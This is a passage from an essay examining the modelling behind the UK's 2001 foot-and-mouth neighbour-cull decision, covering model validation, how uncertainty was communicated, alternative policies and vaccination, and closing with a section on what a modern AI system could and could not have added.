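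However, the new study used an adapted version of the Cambridge and Edinburgh researchers' 2001 model, and two of the original modellers, Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse, co-wrote it. The team had improved the model, for example by estimating separate parameters for five regions, but they estimated those parameters from the 2001 epidemic. A good match with that epidemic is therefore closer to calibration than to validation.

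This matters most if the model left out another cause of the decline. If farmers began disinfecting vehicles and staying away from each other's land in late March, a model with a fixed rate of transmission would attribute the resulting fall in cases to the cull and predict a much worse epidemic without it. To test for this, researchers could let transmission change over time for reasons other than culling and see whether the estimated benefit of the cull remained.

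The study is still useful evidence. It includes results that are unfavourable to the 2001 policy, such as an estimate that poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. It also found that culling livestock on neighbouring farms slightly increased the losses in simulated outbreaks that began in places with few livestock, such as Norfolk. But the 95% ranges cover only chance variation within one model and leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. The study makes it plausible that the cull saved farms, but provides little independent confirmation that it did.

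### What scientists and Parliament heard about uncertainty

In *Wrong, but Useful*, Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013) studied how people talked about the uncertainty in such models. They conducted 24 interviews with scientists, policy-makers and advisers, and compared these with scientific papers and official reports.

King told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under various policies. A scientific paper about the same modelling claimed only that people could use the model to "explore the expected impact" of different policies. An MP who heard only King's version might reasonably have thought that the models had settled the question.

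Descriptions of the data also varied. One paper presented the records of farms and livestock as an unusual opportunity for research, and detailed their errors only in an online supplement. In an interview, a modeller said that the people who kept the farm database mainly needed postal addresses, and that its coordinates could put a farm in the middle of the North Sea. Another modeller said it was difficult to persuade policy-makers to rely on a model while telling them that it was wrong. Some people who used the models' results wanted to know more about the uncertainty but felt unable to judge it, so they relied on the modellers.

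King also invited the MPs to compare Imperial College's forecast of 29 March with what had happened, and said the agreement was "not bad". The two curves look alike, but the forecast assumed that vets would meet both targets. The National Audit Office found that, after 27 March, vets finished the slaughter within 24 hours on 51% of the infected farms it analysed, and within 48 hours on 45% of the neighbouring ones. They never culled about a seventh of the neighbouring farms that officials had selected. Yet cases at first fell faster than forecast, even with less culling than the modellers had assumed, so something else was probably slowing the spread too.

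King testified after the cull, so his testimony shows how he defended the models, not what ministers heard in March. It is also unclear how much the models influenced the decision. The National Audit Office describes them as the basis for it, but one modeller told Christley and colleagues that officials generally used them to reinforce decisions they had already made. If that is right, a better model might not have changed the policy.

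### Checking the cost of delay

Officials had ten days between sending out the data on 13 March and making the decision on 23 March. The harm from delay was the easiest thing to check, because it needed only the daily case counts. Vets confirmed 144 new cases between 5 and 14 March and 295 in the next nine days, and this doubling was a good reason to act quickly. Another doubling would have meant about 590 new cases in the following nine days. There were actually 395, and many of those farms must have caught the virus before the cull began.

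The worst-case forecast of 1,000 cases a day in mid-May deserved more scrutiny. To reach that number from about 33 a day in mid-March, cases would have had to keep doubling about every 11 days for more than seven weeks. By 29 March, the modellers had reduced the forecast to about 400 a day. The epidemic peaked at 50 a day on 30 March. The forecast assumed that the policy would stay the same, so the lower peak does not prove it wrong, but such a large revision within eight days shows how uncertain it was.

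Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, later tested a much simpler forecast:

new cases per day = rCᵖ

C is the total number of cases so far, r sets the speed of growth, and p shows whether growth is slowing. If p is 1, growth is exponential, so new cases double whenever the total doubles. With 20 to 30 days of data, the estimate of p was about 0.6, so doubling the total would raise new cases by only about 52%. This formula gave useful forecasts for the next ten days, while forecasts from an exponential formula became steadily worse.

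A statistician could in principle have done this calculation in an afternoon in March 2001, but the data series starts on 6 February, two weeks before anyone had confirmed the disease, so some of its dates must have been reconstructed later. The formula also doesn't represent causes, so it could have cast doubt on the worst case but could not have shown what a cull would do.

The harm from delay differed between parts of the policy. Faster slaughter on infected farms needed little further evidence, since vets were going to kill those animals anyway. The neighbour cull was irreversible for each farm, but unlike a release of insects, the government could start it in one region and stop it on any day. The government therefore had options between culling neighbours everywhere and doing nothing.

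### Looking for a rival explanation

The agreement between the three teams was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same ministry data, and the review by Haydon and colleagues points out that all the models covered a narrow range of policies. According to the National Audit Office's chronology, the Imperial and Cambridge teams met on 29 March, six days after the decision, to compare their models' output. They could have spent at least a day on this comparison before the decision.

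The pattern of infection also had a credible rival explanation. The ministry classified 78% of cases as "local spread", which meant only that the farm was within three kilometres of another infected one. The virus might have passed between animals through the air, or on the boots and vehicles of people moving between farms. Either process would produce clusters of neighbouring cases, so a model based on distance could fit both. But killing the neighbours' animals might be the only way to stop airborne spread, while strict disinfection might work with far less killing if people were carrying the virus.

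Nobody could have built and tested a full rival model of spread by vehicles and visitors in ten days, but the modellers could have asked field vets how they thought the virus was spreading and which cases a distance-based model could not explain. The route of spread became important again in July, when the government imposed strict vehicle controls around Thirsk in Yorkshire. It later extended these controls to other areas, and the National Audit Office considers them important in ending the outbreak.

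### Testing predictions while the cull was under way

Before 23 March, the teams could have withheld the latest week of cases from their models and tried to predict it. This would have tested their forecasts of the epidemic's growth, but not their counterfactual claim about culling neighbours. The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease*, a page by Keeling's research group, describes the fitting of parameters in 2001 as "somewhat ad-hoc" because the aim was to produce useful predictions quickly. Ad-hoc fitting is understandable in an emergency, but it made such a test more important.

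Once the cull began, vets could have tested a random sample of the neighbouring farms they culled. They got usable test results from only 5% of those farms, and 30% of the farms tested had the virus. That figure probably overstates the true rate, because vets often sampled animals that already looked ill. If they had tested 100 farms chosen at random and found the virus on five, the true rate would probably have been between 2% and 11%, although some newly infected animals would still have tested negative. The laboratory was very busy, but it handled more than 100 farms in a single week at the peak. By mid-April, ministers could have had much better evidence about what the cull was achieving.

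### Checking what the policy was meant to achieve

The modellers compared only a few policies, so the top-ranked one was unlikely to have come first by chance. The more important problem was that the models were designed to reduce the number of cases and farms affected, and left out losses to other businesses. Tourism and related businesses lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion, compared with £0.6 billion for farming and the food industry, because closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses kept visitors away. In the *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*, an official recalls that policy discussions concentrated on fighting the disease without fully considering the rural economy.

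In the later simulations, the best cull depended on the objective. Culling all neighbours led to the fewest farms losing animals. Culling every farm within 0.8 kilometres ended the epidemic about two months sooner, but some 1,900 more farms lost animals. A minister might have chosen the larger cull out of concern for tourism or the smaller one out of concern for farmers. The government could have asked the modellers for both figures before 23 March, along with the effect of meeting the 24-hour target without culling any neighbours.

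### Staged alternatives and vaccination

The government could have begun the neighbour cull in the worst-hit areas and let vets decide farm by farm elsewhere. Wales allowed local veterinary judgement from the start. Alex Donaldson, a virologist on the government's scientific advisory group and later one of its critics, proposed treating sheep and cattle differently. Exposed sheep could carry the virus unnoticed, so culling them was reasonable, but vets could watch cattle closely and kill them only if they fell ill.

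The strongest argument against this approach in March was the shortage of vets. Officials had abandoned routine patrols around infected farms in Cumbria, so a plan that depended on frequent inspections could have failed there. Haydon and colleagues consider ease of management one of the main arguments for the neighbour cull. Ease of management justified a simple rule in Cumbria for a few weeks, but it was a weaker reason to impose the rule where there were fewer cases and enough vets.

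European law allowed emergency vaccination alongside slaughter, and ministers discussed it with scientists on 29 March, two days after the cull started. In April, the government considered vaccinating cattle in Cumbria and Devon, with 500,000 doses immediately available, but the plan did not have enough support among farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers.

Officials had good reasons to hesitate over vaccination. Animals need time to develop protection after vaccination, and the University of Warwick explains that tests at the time could not easily distinguish vaccinated animals from infected carriers. The Netherlands vaccinated animals during its own outbreak that spring, then killed them so that exports could resume. Vaccination might therefore have kept the choice open without saving the animals. In later simulations, the best results came from carefully targeted vaccination combined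 with slaughter on infected farms and those with known links to them. Officials could not have arranged a national vaccination programme in ten days, but they could have sought agreement for one in Cumbria before committing to the neighbour cull.

### Reviewing the advice in time

King formed the scientific advisory group on 24 March, the day after the decision, and chaired most of its meetings. The modelling teams were at its core, so the people who had recommended the cull were also the main judges of its progress. Donaldson, a member, disagreed in print, but his paper appeared on 12 May, after more than three-quarters of the eventual cases had occurred.

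No simulation could have passed the strictest tests on the graded scale within ten days. But two or three outsiders, including a statistician and a vet with experience of the disease, could have reviewed the advice over a weekend. They could have asked which assumptions the teams shared and reported any disagreement directly to ministers. The government could also have set a date, perhaps 10 April, for the policy to end unless new evidence supported it. Instead, a month passed before the first major relaxation of the policy.

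The evidence available on 23 March strongly supported faster slaughter and more vets, and reasonably supported culling livestock on neighbouring farms in crowded areas such as Cumbria. It gave much weaker support for an almost automatic national rule.

### What an AI system would have changed

An AI system could have done much of the technical checking before the decision. It could have rebuilt all three models, run them on the same data and shown where they differed. It could also have searched for conditions in which culling on neighbouring farms led to the loss of more farms than it saved. Tildesley and colleagues published such results for individual counties eight years later, but a modern system might have produced them within a day or two. It could also have compared the farm database with maps and flagged any farm whose recorded coordinates were in the sea.

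An AI-generated simulation in 2001 would have had no data on how many infected sheep were on hillsides that no vet had visited. It could not have provided more vets or persuaded farmers to accept vaccination, and it might have made the advice seem more certain than it was. Models in which risk depended on distance would probably have favoured culling animals on neighbouring farms, but even many such models agreeing would not have shown whether the virus was travelling through the air or on people's boots. Testing a current system on the 2001 epidemic cannot settle how well it would have done, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of how the outbreak ended.

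The greatest benefit might have been speed. According to the University of Warwick page, rapid culling from the start and an earlier neighbour cull would have reduced the impact to a quarter of what it was. That estimate comes from the defenders' model, and acting sooner would also have meant acting on less data. But if an AI system had given the same advice on 14 March, officials could have spent the next nine days comparing the models, questioning field vets and seeking agreement on vaccination, and still decided by 23 March.
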